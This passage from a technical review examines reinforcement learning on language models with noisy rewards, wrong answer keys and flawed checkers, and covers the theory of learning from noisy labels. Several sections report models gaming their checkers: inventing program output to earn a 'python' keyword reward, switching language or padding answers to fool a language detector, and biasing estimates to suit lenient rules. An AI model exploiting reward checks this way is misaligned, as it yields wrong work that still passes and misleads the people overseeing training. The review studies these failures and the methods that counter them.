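The evidence from Lv and colleagues' flipped questions is weaker. The failed run at 50% flips is a random-reward control, but unboxed answers always counted as wrong before the flip, so the reward at 40% flips still favoured boxed answers. Some of the gain could have come from learning the format. They report no run that rewarded format alone, and their run with the phrase reward scored within two points of the run at 40% flips.

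The code experiments by Plesner and colleagues raise the same concern, because the flips never removed the penalty for answers without code. When the flips were separate 50% draws, which made the test results uninformative on average, the best score in a single run still rose by 29 points, compared with 41 for correct rewards. Much of the improvement may therefore not have required learning which programs worked.

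## Training on wrong answer keys

Unlike a random flip, a wrong answer key repeats its error every time the question comes up, and it often rewards a mistake the model already tends to make. Shao and colleagues found that a model gained almost as much from such keys as from correct ones, but a later audit showed that at least a sixth of their "wrong" labels were right. In the follow-up experiment, models trained on truly wrong labels scored about nine points lower than models trained on correct ones, and no better than models trained with a format reward. This is good evidence against training on bad answer keys, but weak evidence about random flips.

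### Flipped rewards and wrong labels in one group

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question. Two are correct, four share one mistake, and two are wrong in other ways. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Reward | 2 correct answers | 4 answers with the shared mistake | 2 other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Correct key, all rewards flipped | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
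| The shared mistake as the key | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| A key that no answer matches | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random flips tend to average out over repeated visits to the same question. If the answer key is the shared mistake, every visit reinforces that mistake until all eight answers agree and the question no longer affects training.

Wrong labels on different questions may still partly cancel. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared the updates from majority-vote labels with those from correct labels on five models. The errors in the votes were as unrelated across questions as random rewards, so they barely changed the update's direction in a large batch. Randomly flipping up to 30% of correct labels also left the direction intact, but flipping the same proportion by a shared rule destroyed it. However, these measurements cover updates at particular checkpoints, and training on correct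 rewards still gave better final results. A permanently wrong label could do little harm in any one step, yet its effect on its own question could accumulate as training returns to that question many times.

### Rewarding the most common mistake

Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training question from the model before training, and used the most common answer as the label. They kept only the questions where the label disagreed with the answer key, and rewarded answers that matched the label. After 300 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 73.5%, five points below its score with correct rewards.

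They suggest two reasons. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the rewarded reasoning may be mostly sound. The reward also requires an answer that the checker can extract, which makes it partly a format reward.

As with random rewards, much of the gain came from answering with code. By step 150 the model solved 121 more of the 500 test questions than before training, 71 of them questions where it had switched from words to code. But the gain on MATH-500 was just as large when the researchers rewarded only answers that matched the wrong labels and contained no Python, although the gains on AMC and AIME shrank. The format reward had stopped working under the same restriction, so wrong labels seem to encourage some other useful habit too. Shao and colleagues suggest that this may be repeating itself less.

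### Auditing the wrong labels

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of these labels by hand and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise the right answer written in a different notation.

They then cleaned the whole set in four steps:

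1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers to each question, given the question and the original key.
2. A program, Math-Verify, compared the supposedly wrong label with the list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches the program had missed, such as the same value in another form.
4. The researchers inspected 100 random cases, added any error patterns to GPT-5's instructions and repeated the process with a new sample.

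The pipeline removed 16.4% of the questions, leaving 12,769. If GPT-5 Pro listed a wrong answer by mistake, the pipeline would at worst lose a usable question. The GPT-5 judge made no errors in the last sample of 100, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

In the first check, however, 40% of the labels were correct. If the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. The cleaning may therefore have missed some correct labels, in which case truly wrong labels do more harm than the experiment measured. The clean final sample is evidence that it did not miss many, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

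### Results after cleaning

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty for about 600 steps, or three passes over the questions. On MATH-500, the model trained only on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower than the model trained on correct labels. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC. The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one trained on a format reward, and did worse on some tests.

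The model learned wrong labels more easily than correct ones. Its average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels, and its entropy was 9% lower. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model earns rewards for answers it already tends to give and has little incentive to explore. The higher reward comes partly from the design, because each wrong label began as the model's most common answer.

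The trained model also solved a narrower range of problems. It beat the untrained model only when each had a single attempt. With more attempts, its pass@k was up to 6.1 points lower, whereas training on correct labels raised pass@k. We would expect this if training concentrates probability on one answer per question and that answer is wrong.

Answers also became shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME compared with 1,343 after training on correct labels. Zhu and Kang interpret this as weaker reasoning, but common mistakes may take fewer steps to reach.

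The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, with no threshold below which it disappeared. For question-level flips on code, by contrast, the loss was small up to 20% and then grew steeply as the average signal approached zero. With 50% wrong labels, training still rewards the right answer on half of the questions every time they appear, and the mistakes on the other half don't all push the model in one direction.

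### Why the loss was larger than before

The gap between correct and wrong labels on MATH-500 was 5 points in the first study and 9 in the second. Zhu and Kang attribute the smaller gap in the first study to the correct labels hidden in its data. This seems to explain only part of the roughly 4-point difference. On their curve, the average loss grows by about 0.9 points for every additional 10% of wrong labels, so 16.4% correct labels should recover about 1.5 points.

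Longer training probably matters too. The run on wrong labels peaked around step 200 and then declined, while the run on correct labels kept improving until about step 600. Shao and colleagues stopped at step 300, after about 1.3 passes over their wrong labels. Since the same errors repeat on every pass, a third pass should do more harm than the first.

Differences in training length may also explain why the two studies got conflicting results for format rewards. In the first study, wrong labels beat the format reward by only about two points at step 150. The lead grew to ten points by step 300 because the format run declined. In the second study, the format run stayed stable and the run on wrong labels declined.

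A run on the uncleaned labels with the new settings would show how much the hidden correct labels contributed, but Zhu and Kang don't report one.

### What the audit refutes

Zhu and Kang say that earlier findings of robustness to noise are invalid. Their results undermine the claim that a model can learn almost as well from entirely wrong labels as from correct ones, but they don't refute the main argument of Shao and colleagues, that training on wrong labels brings out habits from pre-training rather than teaching mathematics. If wrong labels work no better than a format reward, that fits this argument quite well.

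The audit also doesn't affect the experiments by Lv and colleagues, who used a correct answer key and flipped the rewards of whole questions at random, so hidden correct labels can't explain their result. Zhu and Kang object that real checkers are usually deterministic. This is a fair reason to doubt that the result carries over to practice, but Zhu and Kang didn't repeat the experiment, and their data don't contradict its result.

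They also tested five variants of GRPO with 50% wrong labels, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and a gradient correction given the true noise rate. None was consistently better than ordinary GRPO, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels. DAPO's filter shouldn't help much here, because it keeps questions whose wrong labels match some of the model's answers. It discards questions whose wrong labels match none of them, but those questions do no harm anyway.

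### Labels the model can and cannot reproduce

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, build a theory on this difference. They call a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. An active label rewards the model for a mistake, while an inactive one gives every answer a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the question.

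Formally, a label is inactive if the model gives it zero probability. Language models give almost every text some probability, so in practice activity is a matter of degree. A label with probability p appears at least once in a group of G answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. In a group of 16 answers, a label with p = 5% has a 56% chance of appearing, and one with p = 0.1% has a 1.6% chance.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions. For inactive labels, they used text the model was unlikely to write. For active labels, they took one of the model's current wrong answers each time, so these labels could change between visits, unlike an ordinary wrong key. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge was:

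| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

The untrained model scored 24.8 on mathematics and 27.7 on the other tests. Active labels did more harm than inactive ones in every comparison, and training with 90% active labels left the model worse than before. With 90% inactive labels, the model gained 11 points on mathematics from just 80 correctly labelled questions.

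On mathematics, scores with the two kinds of label differ by less than two points at corruption rates between 30% and 70%, so rewarded mistakes can't account for most of the loss there. But on two larger models, Qwen3-8B-Base and a distilled Llama, the difference was about six points at 50%. The paper gives one result per setting, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supports the distinction with a different test. Training on majority-vote labels improved a model at first, then quickly made it worse. When the researchers masked the wrong labels, performance stayed stable.

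### The collapse under random numbers

Zhu and Kang also replaced every label with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. Accuracy fell to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though they stopped the run after two passes because it was collapsing. This doesn't obviously fit the theory, because a random number should be an almost inactive label and leave the model about where it started.

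One explanation is that the labels matched the model's answers often enough to affect training. Suppose the model's 16 answers to a question typically include three different whole numbers in the range. The label would then match one of them on 0.3% of questions. With 64 questions per batch, about one training step in six would contain a match. If only one of the 16 answers matches, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87.

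If the optimiser was Adam, it would scale up the small gradients from a batch with almost no rewards, so one of these rare chance matches could move the model about as far as a full batch of useful rewards. There was no KL penalty to limit the drift, and there were almost no correct labels to outweigh the noise.

The matches are also biased towards whole numbers, because a whole number between 1 and 1,000 can earn a reward but a fraction or an algebraic expression can't. Training would therefore favour whole numbers whatever the question, which should lower the model's scores on tests with other kinds of answer. Counting whole-number answers before and after training would test this.

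Yang and colleagues' runs with 90% inactive labels avoided most of these problems. The inactive labels were text rather than plausible numbers, a tenth of the questions had correct labels, the learning rate was a fifth as high, and the runs used a small KL penalty. These differences make the two results compatible, but nobody has yet isolated which one prevented the collapse.

### Replacing suspicious labels during training

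Yang and colleagues noticed that early in training, the model's majority answer became more accurate even on questions with wrong labels. They attribute this to shared parameters, since learning from correctly labelled questions also helps on the others. In their theory, the correct answer gains on the wrong label as long as the share of wrong labels is below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages from correct and wrong labels, and γ measures how much learning the right answer to one question helps with another. Above this threshold, the wrong labels win. The experiments with active labels suggest a threshold between 70% and 90%.

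Their method, online label refinement (OLR), uses this early period to repair the labels. For the first five passes, it only records the most common of the model's eight answers to each question and the share of answers that agree with it. After that, it replaces the label with the current majority answer if two conditions hold:

- The majority's share has been rising by more than 0.05 per pass, according to a fitted straight line.
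- The current majority answer is also the one that has most often been the majority so far.

For example, if the majority answer's share over five passes is 3/8, 3/8, 4/8, 5/8 and 6/8, the fitted slope is 0.10 per pass. If the majority answer was the same in every pass, it becomes the new label; otherwise the old label stays.

Averaged over the five noise levels, OLR raised mathematics scores by 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 points with active ones. At 50% noise, more than 90% of the answers it selected as labels were correct. OLR also outscored training on majority votes alone, which ignores the labels. Majority voting scored 36.9 on mathematics, slightly above ordinary GRPO with half the labels wrong, while OLR scored 44.9 with inactive labels and 41.9 with active ones.

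The gain with active labels depends heavily on the slope threshold. At 50% noise, OLR added 6.4 points with a threshold of 0.05, but it lowered the score by 0.1 points with 0.025 and added only 1.3 points with 0.075. A real effect would probably vary more smoothly, so the 6.4-point gain may be partly due to chance. With inactive labels, OLR raised the score at every threshold, by 1.6 to 8.8 points. On the two larger models, it added 0.3 to 1.2 points on mathematics.

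Majority answers are also least reliable where wrong labels are most likely to be active. If the model's most common answer matches the wrong answer in the key, training rewards that answer, its share rises, and OLR leaves it in the key.

### How tolerance varies with model and subject

Rahman and colleagues corrupted answer keys for several models in three subjects. For each question they chose to corrupt, they sampled 96 answers from the model and used the most frequent wrong one as the label. They had already removed questions that the model always or never solved in 16 attempts, so nearly all of these labels should have been active. Each full training set had 2,048 questions, and training lasted 496 steps, or about 15 passes through the set.

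With up to 30% wrong labels, most models scored close to their results with correct labels. Beyond that, they diverged:

| Models and subject | Result with more wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Qwen on mathematics and science | Kept improving with up to 70% wrong labels |
| Qwen on graph puzzles | Generalised worse from 50% |
| Llama on mathematics and science | Generalised worse from 50% |

This more optimistic result is closer than it seems to the steady decline that Zhu and Kang found, because a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise could easily count as close to clean. The two studies also chose wrong labels differently. Zhu and Kang used only questions where the wrong label was the model's most common answer. Rahman and colleagues used the most common wrong answer, which on many questions is less common than the right one and so is rewarded less often.

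They link tolerance of wrong labels to saturation, the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. On eight correctly labelled mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate, Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55. The models that saturated faster tended to tolerate fewer. On mathematics, Llama's training reward barely changed with the number of wrong labels, which suggests it was memorising the labels rather than learning a method that led to them.

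However, saturation speed only roughly predicts how many wrong labels a model tolerates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 150 steps to saturate on graph puzzles and lost accuracy at 50% wrong labels, while Qwen2.5-1.5B took 161 steps on science, where the Qwen models tolerated 70%. With seven combinations of model and subject, the effect of saturation speed is also hard to separate from other differences between Qwen and Llama.

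A further experiment gives better evidence that earlier training matters. With 70% of the labels wrong, Llama-3.2-3B did best when it had first been trained on mathematical text and then on worked solutions. Preparation with worked solutions alone produced no meaningful improvement. The two-stage preparation had also helped the model learn from majority votes.

### Human errors in database queries

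The wrong labels so far were artificial, but Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They sampled 600 training items and corrected 372 of them (62%). One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty item, another checked it, and a third settled disagreements.

They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected items. A query received a reward of 1 if it returned the same result as the reference query. After ten passes, the models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separate set of corrected test questions. The loss appeared in every model, including a Llama, so it isn't specific to Qwen.

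This is the most practically relevant result, because nobody designed the errors to be easy or hard to reproduce. But it doesn't show how much harm the wrong labels themselves did, because the original set had only 228 correct items, so the models trained on it also had far fewer good examples. Training on those 228 items alone would separate the two effects. If that worked as well as training on all 600 corrected items, the performance gap would come from rewarding wrong queries, and deleting the faulty items would be enough. If it worked no better than training on the original set, the wrong labels would be mostly harmless, and only correcting them would help.

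## Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random checker errors with errors that follow a pattern, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain word. Random errors and patterned rejections of correct answers mostly did little harm. But when the checker accepted wrong answers according to a pattern, models finished at least 16 points below those trained without checker errors, and with one keyword they lost almost all ability to do the task. The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of this damage.

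### Decimal sums with an exact checker

The models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The problems came from *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of over 100 programs that generate problems of adjustable difficulty and check the answers. Egashira and colleagues set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with correct rewards.

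The library can generate as many problems as needed for training. Each step used 64 new problems with four answers each, and the researchers measured the checker's error rates on these same 256 answers. Because no problem appeared twice, memorised answers couldn't distort the measurements.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps, then tested them on 500 new problems. Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1), in percent, was:

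| Injected error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack `\[` | 85.1 | 84.6 |
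| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly than with correct rewards but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy levels off well below that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls. Three random seeds gave the same outcomes, as did a shorter set of runs on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3.

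### Random errors and rejected correct answers

Egashira and colleagues classify the random errors as delays, which fits the theory of Rad and colleagues. The clearest exception is the OLMo run with half its correct answers rejected, which finished 13.5 points below the clean run. This could still be a delay, because the learning rate fell towards zero by the end of training, so a slow run could not catch up.

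Rejecting correct answers that used the `\[` marker, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, did little lasting harm to Qwen. Models often use this marker after clean training. When they lost the reward for using it, they stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic as usual. The opposite rule, which required the marker, lowered OLMo's score by 9 points.

The checker that rejected correct answers in English began with a false negative rate near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. In both cases the false negative rate then fell quickly, and accuracy rose after a longer delay.

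A model that avoids a false negative still has to answer correctly to earn the reward, so training keeps favouring correct answers. But the model must be able to avoid the error. If a checker rejected every answer on one topic, the model would learn nothing from training on that topic.

### Accepting near misses

The near-miss rule accepts a wrong answer if its relative error is below a threshold. With a 10% threshold and a true answer of 79.637, it accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. The false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, which left few reward differences within groups to learn from, and accuracy levelled off.

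The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing errors only above the true answer, or only below it. This rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more harm, especially to OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the rule pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Suppose a model's answers scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 3% of the true value. Under the two-sided 10% rule, aiming at the exact answer earns a reward 99.9% of the time, so the model gets almost no reward for extra precision. If the checker accepts only answers 0 to 10% above the true value, aiming at the exact answer succeeds half the time, while aiming 5% too high succeeds 90% of the time, so the rule rewards a bias toward overestimating.

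Even the two-sided rule can cause a collapse. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already received instruction training, collapsed at every threshold tested except 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues think it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding those answers put little pressure on it to improve.

### "Certainly" and "python"

The two keyword rules differ only in the word, but the models learned different behaviours from them. With "Certainly", a typical answer opens with the word and then works through the sum correctly. With "python", the model writes a short program to do the calculation. It can't run the program, so it invents the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

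Neither rule requires more than one word, but "python" usually occurs in answers with code, so rewarding the word also reinforces writing code. Writing code helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, so whether a trigger does harm depends on the model and the task as well as the checker.

Both rules eventually remove the training signal, because every answer ends up containing the keyword. With "Certainly", Qwen stopped improving but still solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training. With "python", this figure was only 4.0%, compared with 86.2% for the untrained model.

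To learn a trigger, the model also has to produce it during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the rule based on that word had no effect on it. Rules that accepted any answer within a certain length range mostly just delayed learning, because the models rarely hit the required range. The exception was a range around 300 tokens, which is close to the length that answers reach in clean training.

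### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To predict which triggers do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. Let Sₜ be the set of sampled answers that contain trigger t, and A*ᵢ the advantage that answer i would get from a correct checker. The conditional advantage is

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A*ᵢ, summed over the answers in Sₜ

A trigger's conditional advantage is positive if answers with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. In the earlier group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 ≈ +0.58. If it appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

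The researchers estimated this for three-word phrases in 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo. They kept phrases that occurred in 5–15% of answers and trained a separate model on each of about 60, with the checker accepting any answer that contained the phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward | What the model learned |
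|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | Uses the phrase in correct additions |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in correct additions |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | Answers correctly without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | Repeats the instructions instead of answering |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tend to spread along with correct answers and lead to a plateau, even if they start out rare. If the conditional advantage is negative, the outcome depends on how common the trigger is. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, but the rarer phrase disappeared and the more common one caused a collapse.

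The reason a rewarded phrase disappears isn't obvious, because an answer that contains it always gets the full reward and so never has a negative advantage. The pressure against the phrase probably comes from groups where no answer contains it. Training on those groups favours correct answers and so discourages the habits that go with wrong ones. If the phrases were spread evenly over the questions, "let me verify" would appear in about 22% of groups of four and "reason step by" in 42%. The rarer phrase would leave the model more groups with correct rewards to learn from.

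Gupta and Joshi say that the drop in accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four examples don't fit this simple product, because it is largest in absolute size for "to the result", where accuracy only plateaued. The sign of the conditional advantage has to be considered separately from the frequency. The test also covers a narrow range of frequencies, and 18 of the runs stopped before the planned 300 steps.

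How often a model exploits a loophole at the start of training does not fully predict how soon the exploit becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with a known loophole and measured how long it took for at least half of the answers to exploit it. Some models that exploited it more often at the start took longer to reach that point. The learning rate, the order of the questions and the number of answers per question also changed the timing.

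### A trigger that pays only half the time

Egashira and colleagues also tested unreliable keyword rules, which rewarded a wrong answer with the trigger only with probability p. At p = 0.8, the trigger "python" no longer caused a complete collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about step 100 and ended below the clean level. At p = 0.5, the models didn't exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with correct rewards.

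Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low. But conditional advantage depends only on correct rewards, so changing p can't affect its initial value. A comparison of expected rewards explains the result better. If answers with the trigger are correct with probability a, they earn on average

p + (1 − p)·a

Suppose the verifier rewards a wrong answer with probability p if it contains "python". Answers without the word get an average reward equal to their accuracy. If answers with code are almost always wrong, those containing "python" get an average reward of about p. At p = 0.5, using the word gives a higher reward only until the model can solve half the problems without it. At p = 0.8, the model has to reach 80% accuracy, which gives the habit more time to spread. At p = 1, ordinary answers can never get a higher average reward.

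An unreliable trigger also leaves the model some incentive to answer correctly. Among answers that contain the trigger, correct ones always earn a reward, while wrong ones earn it only with probability p. At p = 1, wrong answers that contain the trigger are rewarded as often as correct ones.

### Why J before training does not predict the outcome

With a keyword rule, the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that contain the keyword. If that share is 5% before training, J is 0.95, which is better than for any of the random errors in the table. If training raises the share to 95%, J falls to 0.05. J measured before training would therefore rank a rare but harmful keyword above rewarding each wrong answer with 50% probability, which lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points.

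Measuring J throughout training wouldn't fully solve the problem. The keyword rules never reject a correct answer, so J equals 1 − FPR and can't be negative. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts a steady fall only when J is negative, yet Qwen fell from 20.6% to 0.6% under the "python" rule.

The theory treats each question separately, but a model can apply one habit to all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a tiny model that multiplied single digits. Their checker accepted one wrong answer to each of 64 questions. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, which left the checker's error rate unchanged. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training with GRPO lowered this share by 10 percentage points when each question had a different accepted wrong answer, and raised it by 66 points when all the questions had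 the same one.

When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the model and trained the copies with another algorithm, the result no longer depended on whether questions shared a mistake. A keyword that works on every question resembles the shared mistake in their experiments, but the learning rate also affected whether wrong answers spread. Their model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the size of the effect may be different in language models.

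An audit before training can still help if it looks at more than the error rate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task where they could score explanations exactly. They tested each flawed checker on prepared texts, measuring how often it preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored them too high or too low on average. These measurements, together with a short trial run to see how quickly rewards saturated, predicted the type of outcome. One checker couldn't detect irrelevant reasons, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. Another checked only the decision, and 137 of 150 steps gave no training signal, much like the plateaus in Egashira and colleagues' work.

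However, the size of the damage didn't replicate across setups. The audit also requires correct scores for the prepared texts, and those texts must include the behaviour the model will later exploit.

### Alternating with a correct checker

Egashira and colleagues tested whether replacing the flawed checker with the exact one at regular intervals during training could prevent the damage. For errors that caused a plateau, using the exact checker once every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse slightly. Preventing the collapse required using the exact checker every second step.

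In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the false positive rate still rose to 1. Once the flawed checker accepted every answer, it had no further effect, so the models learned only from the steps with correct rewards. If one step in ten has correct rewards, a run of 500 steps has 50 useful steps.

A collapse is harder to reverse because a correct checker can help only if the model still produces some correct answers to reward. At Qwen's final accuracy with "python", only about 2% of groups of four answers would contain a correct one, or one or two of the 64 groups in a step. At its accuracy with "Certainly", about 80% of groups would contain both correct and wrong answers. These figures assume that all problems are equally hard, but they suggest that correct rewards have to come before the harmful habit becomes dominant.

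*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a training record containing only the flawed checker's verdicts looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Researchers therefore need some independent check of correctness to know when to step in.

As an alternative to alternation, they audit some of the accepted answers throughout training and use the results to steer updates away from known errors. They tested this on a small Qwen model that had to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that examined only the last two digits. Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers after training, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. The model began with a mix of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, so auditing could influence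 training before correct answers became rare.

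## The theory of learning from noisy labels

Methods for correcting noisy rewards come from the theory of classification, where a learner infers a rule from examples, some of them wrongly labelled. Random errors in fewer than half of the labels only increase the amount of data the learner needs. A learner that knows the error rates can also cancel the errors on average. Neither result covers errors that depend on the content of an example, such as those the keyword rules cause. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the learner produces its own examples.

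### The one-half threshold and its data cost

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, describe a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers. During training the official searches every traveller, and each search gives the wrong result with probability f, whoever the traveller is. From a list of N candidate rules, the official then picks the one that disagrees with the fewest search results.

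Suppose a rule misjudges a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a search result if exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens at the rate

d(1 − f) + (1 − d)f = f + (1 − 2f)·d

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees at rate f. A rule that misjudges at least a share ε of travellers disagrees more often, by at least (1 − 2f)·ε. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so flips multiply the data cost by 1/(1 − 2f)². The argument guarantees a rule with an error below ε, except with probability δ, after

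m = 2·ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2f)²)

examples. For 1,000 candidate rules, an error of at most 20% and a 2% chance of failure, this gives:

| Flip rate f | 1 − 2f | Data cost relative to f = 0 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 576 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 900 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 3,598 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 14,392 |

These totals overestimate the number of examples needed. With clean labels, for example, 55 would be enough, because the official could keep any rule that fits every search. How the totals compare with each other is more informative than their absolute size.

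At f = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses, and no amount of data helps. Above 0.5 they carry information again, but the rule that fits them best is the opposite of the correct one. The official therefore has to know from some other source that f is below one half. The official doesn't need the exact value, because the lowest rate at which any of the rules disagrees with the labels is an estimate of f.

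The 1/J slowdown that Rad and colleagues derived for Dr. GRPO describes average progress, while the 1/J² factor also accounts for noise. At 40% flips, J is 0.2, so the model needs five times as many steps to move as far on average as it would in clean training. If each update is about as noisy as before, the accumulated noise is then √5 times as large. Matching clean training in both progress and noise would require cutting the learning rate to a fifth and taking 25 times as many steps.

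Errors that an adversary chooses are much worse than random ones. A learner needs 1.56 times as much data if 10% of labels flip at random. If an adversary controls 10% of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error rate much below 10%, however much data it has. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes this limit as well known for several adversarial models.

### An unbiased loss from noisy labels

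Comparing every candidate rule is usually too slow. However, most learning algorithms need only averages over the data, and a learner can recover clean averages from noisy labels. Aslam and Decatur (1994), in *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries*, give a simple formula. Let A be the average of some quantity computed with the reported labels, and B the same average with every reported label reversed. The clean average is

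((1 − f)·A − f·B) / (1 − 2f)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, apply the same idea to the loss, the penalty that a classifier minimises during training, and allow the two kinds of error to have different rates. Let ℓ₁ be the loss of a prediction if the true label is 1, and ℓ₀ its loss if the true label is 0. The aim is to find replacement losses L₁ and L₀, for observed labels of 1 and 0, that equal the true loss on average. A true 1 appears as 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a true 0 appears as 1 with probability FPR, so the conditions are

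(1 − FNR)·L₁ + FNR·L₀ = ℓ₁

FPR·L₁ + (1 − FPR)·L₀ = ℓ₀

To eliminate L₀, multiply the first equation by 1 − FPR, multiply the second by FNR, and subtract. The factor left in front of L₁ is (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR) − FNR·FPR, which simplifies to 1 − FPR − FNR, or J. Solving for L₀ in the same way gives

L₁ = ((1 − FPR)·ℓ₁ − FNR·ℓ₀) / J

L₀ = ((1 − FNR)·ℓ₀ − FPR·ℓ₁) / J

If the FPR is 0.1 and the FNR is 0.2, then J = 0.7. For a classifier that gives label 1 a probability of 0.8, the logarithmic losses are ℓ₁ = 0.22 and ℓ₀ = 1.61, and the replacement losses are L₁ = −0.17 and L₀ = 1.81. When the true label is 1, the noisy label is 1 with probability 1 − FNR = 0.8, so the average replacement loss is 0.8 × (−0.17) + 0.2 × 1.81 ≈ 0.22, which matches ℓ₁.

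The correction widens the gap between the two losses from 1.39 to 1.98, which makes each example's loss noisier. Natarajan and colleagues prove an error bound in which the main term due to limited sample size grows as 1/J.

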